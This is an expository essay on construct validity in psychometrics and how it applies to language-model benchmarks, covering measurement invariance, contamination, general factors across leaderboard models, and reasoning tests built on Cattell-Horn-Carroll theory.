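S. Brian Hood argued in a 2009 article on psychological testing and scientific realism that the causal and inferential accounts complement each other, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree. Borsboom defines what must be true for a thermometer to measure temperature, while Kane's method helps people argue that it does. On this view, the phlogiston example presents no contradiction, because the chemists' interpretation was justified even though their measure was invalid.

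Freiesleben describes a version of this proposal that can include all three accounts. Researchers would use a nomological network to work out what the construct is and Kane's method to deal with practical conclusions. They would add a causal interpretation where they could defend one.

The school's teachers could first write down how they expect reasoning to relate to other things, including performance on problems with misleading patterns. They could then give puzzle books to a randomly chosen half of the pupils for a month. If those pupils' scores on the number series rose but they did no better on circle problems, the school would have evidence that familiarity affects the test scores, though reasoning could still affect them too. Finally, the school would need to justify any use it planned for the scores, such as choosing pupils for a mathematics club.

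Hood's proposal works well as a division of tasks, but it does not settle which account defines "validity" correctly. Hathcoat finds Kane's and Borsboom's approaches consistent only in the minimal sense that a follower of Kane may test Borsboom's causal claim. He thinks they differ over whether validity comes in degrees and whether it includes the consequences of testing. To accept Hood's proposal in full, each side would have to stop presenting its own account as the definition of validity. Borsboom and colleagues would probably refuse, since they offered their definition as a replacement for construct validity theory.

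### Tests without a stated theory

Neither Messick nor Kane holds the view that the second premise describes. Guilford, who equated validity with correlation, came closer to it. Freiesleben's own wording is more careful than the numbered argument. He says that the inferential account offers "limited resources" for developing a theory of a construct, and this criticism is sound. Kane explains when testers need a theory, and Messick lists where they should use it, but neither gives much advice on how to develop one. Hathcoat adds that Kane's approach includes little about what measurement itself means.

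The objection applies more clearly to what researchers do. Ramminger and Jacobs note that even researchers who adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account do not always state the network they rely on. Cronbach later complained of "weak" programmes of validation, which Hathcoat describes as a search for a loose network of poorly defined relations. Some of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not define what their benchmarks were meant to measure.

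Suppose the makers of a benchmark show that models get similar results on new items and on other benchmarks of the same kind, and then publish the benchmark as a test of reasoning. If they wrote out their argument as Kane recommends, they would find no step that leads from success on these tasks to reasoning. His method would reveal the fault that Freiesleben complains about. Leaving out the step is the makers' fault, and nothing in Kane's account justifies it.

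The two approaches still differ in practice. Kane's method lets researchers start with modest claims about a set of tasks and add a theory when they want to claim more. Freiesleben wants them to draw up the network before they write any items. Freiesleben's order is safer for people who already intend to call their test a reasoning test, because once the benchmark is popular they may have little reason to go back and ask what it measures. It would waste the time of an employer who only wants to know which applicants will do good work.

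### Whether networks meet the same demand

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it puts the meaning of the construct first. But a network can't explain what reasoning is until somebody has written down its laws. Cronbach and Meehl describe the form such a network should take and leave the laws about each construct to the researchers who study it. Hathcoat reports broad agreement that nobody has found such a network in education or the social sciences, and adds that perhaps nobody ever will.

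Suppose the teachers drew up an incomplete network for the school's puzzle test, in which reasoning was linked only to number series, letter series, shapes and newspaper puzzles. Familiarity with puzzles would have the same links, so the results would agree with the network whichever of the two the test measured. The teachers would need a further law, for example that good reasoners notice when a pattern breaks down. Under the nomological account they should look for such laws, but the account does not specify them. Kane's account has the same weakness, although a teacher who tried to write out the network would be more likely to notice that something was missing.

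Freiesleben would begin a network with the best available scientific theories, which for psychological constructs come from the study of human beings. He suggests adding relations that researchers extract from how language models represent word meanings, or that they learn directly from data. Relations between word meanings can show that people associate reasoning with logic and planning, which helps to settle what people mean by the word but doesn't show that these abilities are correlated among test takers. Relations learned from data wouldn't help the school if all the data came from series puzzles, because both explanations predict the same correlations there. The network would therefore depend mainly on existing theories.

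Borsboom's account needs a theory just as much. Ramminger and Jacobs compare it with Cronbach and Meehl's account and with the views of Borgstede and Eggert, who reject the concept of validity altogether. Borgstede and Eggert think psychological concepts are a problem because psychologists define them badly, not because nobody can observe what they refer to. They want formal theories that define each concept exactly, and they expect such theories to specify how to measure it. Ramminger and Jacobs conclude that all these authors, despite their philosophical differences, agree that sound measurement in psychology depends on theory.

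Followers of Cronbach and Meehl disagree with followers of Borsboom about what the theory should contain. Ramminger and Jacobs illustrate this with a personality-test question meant to measure conscientiousness. Cronbach and Meehl's followers would predict that people's answers correlate with their punctuality, whereas Borsboom's would explain how conscientiousness affects the answers. For example, conscientious people might read the question carefully, notice that it is ambiguous and answer differently from others. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the answers of air traffic controllers, who are probably very conscientious, with those of a group they expect to be less so.

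For the puzzle test, an explanation of how pupils find their answers would be more useful than another correlation, because the school could use it to decide which new problems to set. The nomological account allows such explanations. Cronbach and Meehl accept any law that connects a construct with something observable, including a law about which mistakes good reasoners avoid.

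## What changes when the test taker is a language model

Suppose the teachers had shown that the school's puzzle test measures reasoning in pupils. A language model could take the same test, but all the evidence about what its score means would come from pupils. A pupil who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head will probably do well in other parts of mathematics, but nobody expects a pocket calculator to solve a word problem just because it can do the same multiplication.

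Psychologists choose a test's questions and decide how to interpret its scores by studying a sample of people, so their evidence covers only the population that the sample represents. Scores on a university admissions test, for example, would not have their usual meaning if the test takers were five-year-olds. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

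All three accounts of validity require new evidence when the test taker changes. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl would need to check whether the correlations that hold among people also hold among models. Borsboom would ask whether models have the attribute the test is meant to measure. Kane would expect new support for every step of the argument that depends on how people behave.

### Measurement invariance

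A test has measurement invariance if test takers from different groups who have the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score, ξ is the attribute, y is any particular level of it, g is the test taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. One group may still score lower on average, provided that it has less of the attribute. Dictation fails the condition for pupils with poor hearing, because they get lower marks than other pupils who spell equally well.

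Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers fit a latent variable model to each group and compare the results. In a simple version, the answer to item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the attribute, and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. If these quantities differ between the groups by more than chance allows, the test is not invariant. A weaker condition requires only that the loadings be equal.

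Sühr and colleagues compared people's and GPT-4's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that scores five personality traits. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for 0.60² = 36% of the variance in their answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. The item loaded almost as strongly (.24) on neuroticism. The analysis excluded 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time.

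Sühr and colleagues concede that a hundred runs of one model are an odd substitute for 470 people, but other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, did not produce invariance either. The item may work differently for models, or open-mindedness may not be a meaningful trait for them. In both cases the item is no use for measuring a model's personality, though the result does not prove that models lack one.

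Average scores can hide such a failure. People's average scores on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the items are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3.0. Its average looks like a typical person's, although its answers don't depend on the questions.

Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions, has 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on legal texts, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say this would increase the model's general intelligence.

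### Contamination and wording

Contamination causes construct-irrelevant variance because some models were trained on more of a test than others. It can also create false convergent evidence. If two reasoning tests leaked onto the same websites, models trained on those sites would do well on both, and scores on the two tests would correlate even if neither measured reasoning.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) points out that contamination affects personality questionnaires too. Their items appear word for word on the web, so a model may answer consistently because it has learned which statements go together in texts. Lin cites studies in which this consistency broke down when the wording was less familiar.

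Developers can undermine a test designed for humans even if its questions don't leak. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that people who know what kind of problem a test contains can work out a general solution themselves and write it into a program. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program for solving geometric analogies, so its scores reflected his reasoning at least as much as the program's.

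Models are also sensitive to changes in wording or formatting that would hardly affect people. Lin reports that GPT models reversed many of their preferences in moral dilemmas when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In other studies, extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Small changes to theory of mind stories can also make models fail the tests.

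This sensitivity lowers a test's reliability, which limits how well its scores can predict anything. If two equivalent wordings of a test correlate .40, scores on either one should correlate at most √0.40, or about .63, with any outcome, even a perfectly measured one. Researchers can write each item in several wordings and average the results, which helps if the effects of wording cancel out. Averaging does not remove the effect of contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers may get the same high score on every wording.

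### Tests designed for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop interpreting models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits and to design tests for models instead. Researchers would start from how models differ from one another. Anxiety might be meaningless for models, and some of the most important differences between models might have no human counterpart. Researchers would then calibrate the tests on models, as psychologists calibrate human tests on people.

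Researchers have not agreed on whether one model counts as an individual or a population, or on what a representative sample of models would be. Models also change so quickly that a sample may soon be out of date. However, researchers can do experiments on models that they could never do on people. For example, they can give every model the same extra training on a type of task before the test, so that differences in familiarity matter less.

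Freiesleben accepts that nomological networks developed for humans may not fit language models, but would still start from them because people apply their expectations of human reasoners to models. A benchmark based on the human network for reasoning keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning.

Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks do not measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence against IntelliBench. All of them might instead reflect the amount of computation used in training. Sühr and colleagues therefore require any test of "machine intelligence" to fit the nomological network for human intelligence as well. Freiesleben agrees that researchers who use the word for a human trait must show that their test fits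 the network for that trait. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers should often use a new word.

Freiesleben accepts that the network for reasoning in models may eventually diverge from the human one. If it does, the word "reasoning" will no longer support the expectations that were his reason for starting with people, and researchers will have to drop the word or keep explaining that it means something else. Lin's proposal of "computational analogs" has a similar problem. The analogue of conscientiousness, for instance, might be a model's tendency to organise its answers systematically, but many people who read that a model is conscientious would expect more than that.

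### How much evidence a claim needs

Lin's dual-validity framework combines methods from psychometrics for working out what a score means with methods from causal inference for judging whether an experiment shows that one thing caused another. Research on models needs both because the same output often serves as both a measurement and the result of an experiment. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim, and each row of the table adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

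| Research | Example of a claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The model can tell which patients' messages express anxiety | Accuracy against a criterion; similar results with different prompts |
| Behavioural characterisation | The model shows anxiety | Evidence that the score measures this construct in models; controlled test conditions |
| Human simulation | The model answers an anxiety questionnaire as students would | A match with students' answers that survives changes in wording and task |
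| Cognitive modelling | The model helps to explain how anxiety works in people | Evidence that its internal processes resemble or illuminate human ones |

An experiment on simulated shoppers shows why the causal tradition matters. Researchers raised a product's price in a prompt from $5 to $8 and asked a language model whether a customer would buy it. The model became more likely to predict a purchase as the price rose. It apparently treated the higher price as a sign that competitors' prices had risen too, so the experiment had changed more than the product's own price. When the researchers added to the prompt that they had set the price as part of an experiment, predicted demand fell as the price rose, as expected.

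Lin also warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants. The answers all come from the same trained network, so counting them as independent people makes the results look far more precise than they are.

### A questionnaire for four models

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a human questionnaire to four language models and judged the answers generally valid. The questionnaire was based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people take up a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Respondents rated 13 statements about Amazon from 1 to 7: five on whether its product recommendations are useful, four on whether they are easy to use, and four on whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 248 people who took the same survey.

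A model tends to give nearly the same answers each time, and without variation there are no correlations to study. Li and colleagues therefore began each run by filling in a random rating for a randomly chosen statement. The model then rated the other statements in random order, with all the earlier ratings in view. Each model completed 500 runs.

For convergent validity, every statement should load at least .50 on its construct. All of them did except one of LLaMA-2's, at .48. GPT-4o's loadings ran from .86 to .94, compared with .78 to .93 for people. For discriminant validity, each construct should be more closely related to its own statements than to the other constructs, and all four models passed. The table shows how the constructs were related. (The labels in the study's own correlation tables do not fit its other results, so the table matches each correlation to the pair of constructs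 that does.)

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of usefulness and ease of use | .33 | .53 | .50 | .67 | .48 |
| Correlation of usefulness and intention to buy | .42 | .62 | .40 | .59 | .53 |
| Correlation of ease of use and intention to buy | .23 | .54 | .36 | .51 | .75 |
| Effect of usefulness on intention | .39 | .46 | .30 | .46 | .22 |
| Effect of ease of use on intention | .11 | .30 | .21 | .19 | .65 |
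| Variance in intention explained | 18% | 44% | 20% | 37% | 60% |

The high loadings mean different things for models and for people. People's ratings of usefulness agree with one another because some people find the recommendations useful and others do not. A model's ratings agree because each run begins with a different random rating and the model keeps its later ratings consistent with the first. Lin describes such consistency as a property of the conversation. The loadings show that the models can recognize similar statements, but they are not evidence that GPT-4o has an opinion of Amazon.

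The discriminant results show slightly more, because a model that only repeated the first number would have produced correlations near 1 between all three constructs, and none of the models did. But the models could have separated the constructs by their wording. All four statements on ease begin with "It is easy to", all five on usefulness begin with "Product recommendations", and all four on intention mention Amazon. A second questionnaire with different phrasing would have helped to separate the effect of the construct from the effect of the wording, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

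Li and colleagues also conclude, by a lenient standard, that the models match people, because usefulness and ease of use have positive effects on intention in every case. Among people, ease of use has about three times the effect of usefulness, but in all four models usefulness has the larger effect. On the nomological account this reversal is a failed prediction, and a shop that relied on the models to decide what to improve would choose the wrong thing.

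Li and colleagues present the study as a test of psychological reasoning, the ability to understand and predict what people think and do. To validate it, they would need to show that models with better results on the questionnaire also do better on other tests of that ability. The newer model in each family gave more consistent answers, but four models are too few to establish a correlation, and newer models are better at most tasks.

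### Which models, and how many

Researchers can avoid artificial variation by comparing different models, but then they have to say what population the correlations describe. Many studies use the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that ran the same benchmarks on thousands of publicly available models until March 2025. Its entries are not a random sample of any population, because people submitted whatever models they had, and companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

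The entries are not independent either. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that many are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries made from 40 base models, 100 from each, and scores within a family correlate .5. The entries then estimate the average score only as precisely as about 79 independent models would (4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5)). A study that treats them as 4,000 independent test takers will greatly overstate the precision of its correlations.

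A larger sample does not solve the problem of a common cause. Suppose that skill in translating Finnish and skill in long division both improve with training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, and have nothing else in common. If each skill correlates .9 with compute, the two skills correlate .9 × .9 = .81 with each other. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains among models with the same compute, is

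(.81 − .9 × .9) / √((1 − .9²)(1 − .9²)) = 0 / .19 = 0.

If the skills had correlated .90 with each other, the partial correlation would be (.90 − .81) / .19, or .47, and they would share something besides compute.

Two skills may depend on a shared ability even if their partial correlation, controlling for compute, is zero. Compute might produce a general ability that improves both skills. If this ability rose exactly in step with compute, controlling for compute would also remove the ability's effect, leaving a partial correlation of zero. To distinguish this case from one with no shared ability, researchers need models in which ability varies separately from compute, such as models trained with the same compute but different methods.

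### Separating size from ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to statistically separate a model's abilities from its size, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Kearns finds faults in two existing methods.

Social scientists use latent factor models, a type of latent variable model. These models leave out the language model's size, so the largest factor can become a proxy for it. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size or compute. In one version, Ruan and colleagues replace size with principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. This method has no error term, so it can count the quirks of one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, as part of an ability. The first component also tends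 to correlate with model size.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

Size affects the abilities, as in a scaling law, and the abilities affect the scores with some error, as in a factor model. The transformation accounts for scores leveling off near chance and near 100%. It is essentially log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where B is the score and c is the score from guessing. On a test with two options per question, for example, a score of 75% becomes log(.25 / .25) = 0.

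Kearns fitted these models to the scores of 4,395 leaderboard entries on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between subtasks was .64 and fell to .48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The table shows the error of four versions of the factor model, measured by RMSEA, where lower is better and anything up to .10 is acceptable.

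| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | .088 | .089 |
| Transformed scores | .062 | .068 |

Adding size made the fit slightly worse by this measure. The versions with size did better on two other indices, AIC and BIC, which improve when a model makes the data more likely and worsen when it has more parameters. Since size was already known to predict scores, this is weak evidence that the factors are real abilities.

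One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained in the version with raw scores and no size. In the full structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. But the version with transformed scores and no size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. A general factor could also be present in another form, because the three factors in the structured model still vary with size and the model allows factors to correlate.

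Kearns also left out each subtask in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from abilities estimated on the other subtasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one subtask. Both methods more clearly beat size alone, by a wide margin, so the scores contain information about models that their size does not.

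### A general factor among models

Other studies have found that one factor dominates. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns reviews, removed near-duplicates from 3,862 leaderboard entries, leaving 591, and found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, but it included only 29 models and its statistical fit was poor.

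Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed the scores of 19 major models on five benchmarks. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. Part of the reason is that developers design each new model to beat the old ones, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together over time. The figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed this trend, so release date doesn't fully explain it. But models released at the same time can differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the rest.

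Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor, but the method produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders must then add up to about zero for every model, and if they vary equally, their average correlation must be about −1/4. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, because two pairs of benchmarks stayed clearly positively correlated.

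Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 leaderboard entries. Treating the six benchmarks as measures of six unrelated abilities, as separate scores might suggest, gave an error of .09 on the measure that Kearns used. A single general ability reduced it to .06, and a structure in which each answer depends on both a general factor and a benchmark-specific factor reduced it to .05. A more flexible version reached .04 but predicted new answers much worse, so it had probably fitted noise. Even the best structure left some items correlated, contrary to the assumption of local independence. Model size accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. Who had submitted the model accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture did.

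### What the factor supports

For Kane, the general factor is good evidence that a model which does well on several of these benchmarks will probably do well on another of the same kind. A company could therefore run fewer of them. The prediction holds only for models like those in the sample and does not extend to tasks unlike the benchmarks, such as the staff work on which Epoch AI's six models fell short.

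On the nomological account, a general factor partly fits the human network, since people's abilities also correlate. But the stronger the factor is, the harder it is to show that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular. Thorndike's subtests of social intelligence had the same problem, because they correlated as strongly with mental alertness as with one another. The account also requires laws that distinguish general intelligence in models from the effects of size and compute, and the factor studies do not provide them.

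On the lenient reading of Borsboom's definition, a benchmark is a valid measure of compute if more compute raises its scores, just as an intelligence test is a valid measure of air pollution. To show that the benchmark also measures a general ability, researchers would need to find a property of the trained models that causes good scores on many tasks. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarises correlations from one that causes them, and factor analysis can establish only the first kind.

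Researchers could go further with an experiment that gives copies of one model equal amounts of extra training on different skills and tests whether improvement in one skill spreads to the others. Even that might not settle the matter quickly. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed as distinct from short-term memory in 1974. Gathering good evidence for the distinction took decades of experiments.

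## Reasoning: a worked network and what the evidence shows

Freiesleben uses reasoning as his worked example because psychologists already have a well-supported nomological network for it. People still mean different things by the word, and a puzzle illustrates why the choice of meaning matters. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. One test item is roughly as follows. David and Mr Zhang know Jack, and Jack and David know Ms Lin. Anyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and anyone who knows Ms Lin comes from Shanghai. Who has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai? The answer is David.

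If reasoning means success on new problems, a model that answers "David" has reasoned, provided the puzzle was new to it. If reasoning means following valid steps, the answer alone doesn't show that the model reasoned, because a model that picked one of the four names at random would be right a quarter of the time. If reasoning is a broad ability that people have alongside others such as memory and speed, one puzzle provides very little evidence of it. A tester would need results on many kinds of problem and an understanding of how those results relate to the other abilities.

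The same performance can count as reasoning under one of these definitions but not another. A student who recites a proof from memory follows valid steps but solves no new problem, and an engineer who finds a fault by a lucky hunch does the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues define "on-the-spot reasoning" as solving novel problems without relying only on what one has already learned, but they take this definition from a theory that treats reasoning as one broad ability among several.

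### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It summarises about a century of factor analysis, in which researchers gave people many tests and looked for a small number of latent variables that could explain the correlations between the scores. Since the late 1990s, it has influenced almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time.

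The theory arranges abilities in three layers, or strata.

| Stratum | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| III | One general factor, *g* | Often interpreted as general intelligence |
| II | Broad abilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
| I | Narrow abilities | Under reasoning: induction (finding the rule behind examples) and deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from premises) |

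The general factor, *g*, reflects the fact that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real attribute, but most accept that a model with a general factor describes the correlations well. That is enough for Cronbach and Meehl's approach, because "reasoning" gets a place in a network if the theory implies that a test of it should correlate with tests of the other broad abilities.

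Some of these links are strong. Freiesleben cites a 1990 article by the psychologists Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal for the link with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. They estimated the correlation between reasoning ability and working memory capacity at .80 to .90 in four samples of people, and asked in their title whether reasoning was little more than working memory.

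Freiesleben calls the contents of the lowest stratum "tasks", such as continuing a sequence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs. For example, continuing number sequences is one way to measure induction, and guessing the rule of an unfamiliar card game is another. A benchmark of number sequences may therefore cover the task of continuing sequences completely and still underrepresent induction.

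### From sequence items to a reasoning score

Freiesleben turns the nomological account into a four-step procedure. A researcher defines the network, builds a benchmark for each task, checks whether the scores are related as the network predicts, and deals with any conflicts.

To define the network, the researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, gives each a weight, and states how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. In Freiesleben's illustration, the tasks include sequences and syllogisms, and reasoning should correlate positively with working memory but not with emotional intelligence (roughly, skill in dealing with emotions). The researcher may add a joint factor such as *g* to explain the positive relations.

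If emotional intelligence is an ability that also falls under *g*, the theory predicts that it correlates positively with reasoning. The researcher has to decide whether it falls under *g* before collecting data, because otherwise either a positive correlation or the lack of one could count as a success.

**Building the task benchmarks.** Each task then needs a set of items. For sequences, Freiesleben suggests items such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and "Monday, Wednesday, Friday". The items must represent the task and be independent of the models. The Fibonacci sequence would probably fail the second requirement, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could continue it from memory. A researcher could keep the rule but change the starting numbers, as in 5, 9, 14, 23, 37, 60, where the answer is 97.

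The researcher also has to justify the scoring rule, which counts one continuation as correct even though every finite sequence fits more than one rule. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a sequence test would normally accept only 32, but in the school's circle problem the next number was 31. The usual justification is that the correct answer follows the simplest rule, but the simplest rule for a test maker may not be the simplest for a model.

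The researcher then checks whether scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with scores on an independently built benchmark of sequences. If people plan to use the scores to predict something, such as which model will fill in tax forms correctly, the researcher checks that prediction too. If the benchmark fails any of these checks, the researcher revises it before it contributes to a reasoning score.

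**Checking the relations.** The reasoning score is the weighted average of the task scores. Here are two invented models.

| | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | .40 | 80% | 60% |
| Syllogisms | .40 | 70% | 65% |
| Planning | .20 | 40% | 85% |
| Reasoning score | | 68% | 67% |

Model A is slightly ahead, but with equal weights Model B would lead by 70% to 63%, so the choice of weights can decide which model "reasons better". Factor analysis can suggest weights for people, but researchers mostly choose the weights for models. Hendrycks and colleagues give induction four of the ten points for reasoning, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, separates such choices from the theory. Psychologists developed the theory independently of any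 debate about AGI, but researchers later adapted the tests and chose the weights, and they should disclose those choices.

The researcher now computes scores for all the models on a leaderboard and looks at the correlations. The procedure seems weakest at this step, because nearly all capability benchmarks correlate positively across models, partly because larger training runs improve everything at once. The predicted positive correlation between reasoning and working memory would therefore probably appear even if the reasoning benchmark measured vocabulary. The prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence would probably fail, however good the benchmark was. Predicting the sizes of correlations, or which of two will be larger, would be a harder test than predicting only whether each is positive or zero.

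If the correlations match the network, then on Freiesleben's account the researcher can say that the benchmark measures reasoning "relative to" that network. If they do not, the researcher revises either the benchmarks or the network and starts again. The data alone do not show which of the two is wrong, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again.

### High on reasoning, low on working memory

Freiesleben's example of a conflict is a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. He cites studies that suggest such a profile, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues. They adapted tests for ten broad abilities and made each ability worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

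| | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reasoning** | **10** | **0** | **7** |
| Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Combinations of these | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Working memory** | **10** | **2** | **4** |

GPT-5's scores of 7 and 4 look like a mismatch, though a milder one than Freiesleben describes. Ten points represent the level of a well-educated adult, so the scores measure how much of each set of tests GPT-5 passed. They don't show whether it is above or below average among models, and a correlation depends on whether models that are above average on one set tend to be above average on the other. This is a reason for caution before blaming the test or the theory for the mismatch.

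One unusual case is also weak evidence about a correlation. Suppose that reasoning and working memory correlate .80 among people and both follow a normal distribution. Among people who are 1.5 standard deviations above average in reasoning, about one in 8,000 would be at least one standard deviation below average in working memory. If the correlation were .50, it would be about one in 46. Finding one such person would not refute the theory at either correlation.

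The detailed scores suggest that the conflict comes from the test. GPT-5 lost six points on working memory, all on tasks involving sound, images, video or a combination of these, and got full marks on text. Similarly, a pupil with poor hearing who forgets half a spoken list may have an excellent memory for written ones. If a researcher compares GPT-5's reasoning about text with its working memory for text, the conflict disappears.

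It disappears too easily, though. GPT-4 also got full marks for text, but no points for reasoning. The items are tasks like remembering a short list of numbers, adding one and reversing the order. Both models could do these, and a test on which everyone gets full marks can't correlate with anything. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 had improved at handling long texts, but this improvement also shows up in its reading score. A better test for models would use text alone and increase the load until they began to fail, for example by asking for fifty changes to a list of three hundred names.

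Rejecting the theory because of GPT-5's scores is harder to justify, since the theory describes people and the scores are not evidence about people. Even a person with such a profile might not disprove it. The patient known as H.M. could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. Psychologists did not conclude from his case that memory and intelligence are unrelated in the population. GPT-5 resembles him in one respect, since it scored zero on storing long-term memories.

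The remaining possible explanation is that the theory does not transfer to models. Besides the general doubt about giving human tests to models, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that it is unclear whether different systems had comparable memory, tools and prompts. There is also a plausible reason why the relation between storage and reasoning may not transfer. People can keep only a few things in mind while they reason, so those who can keep more have an advantage, but a language model can look back at the whole puzzle and everything it has written so far. If models rarely run short of storage, differences in storage will not make some of them reason better than others.

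This explanation predicts that the relation would reappear when storage is scarce. A researcher could test this by giving copies of one model the same problems and letting only some of them keep their notes. A similar difference in memory may already affect published results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to the software company MindStudio, the model took the test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison had less favourable conditions. Part of the gap in scores could therefore come from the memory that the testers supplied.

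For GPT-5, the test is the best thing to doubt first. If models still showed the mismatch on harder tests of text, the next thing to doubt would be the transfer. Researchers could then drop the link with working memory and keep the word "reasoning", since its ordinary meaning seems closer to solving new problems than to having a good short-term memory. On the nomological account, dropping the link would still change the construct, and users who expect a good reasoner to remember instructions would need a warning.

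### How the answers come about

None of these scores show whether a model follows valid steps. One way to test this is to change a problem in ways that should not matter. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Some small models lost several percentage points, while GPT-4o lost about 0.3.

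Such a drop could come from contamination or from new numbers that make the arithmetic harder. In a more informative experiment, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by about 17.5% for o1-preview, then one of the best models. Subtracting the five suggests that the models were matching phrases to operations. People also make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant facts, and the study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that this weakness is unique to models.

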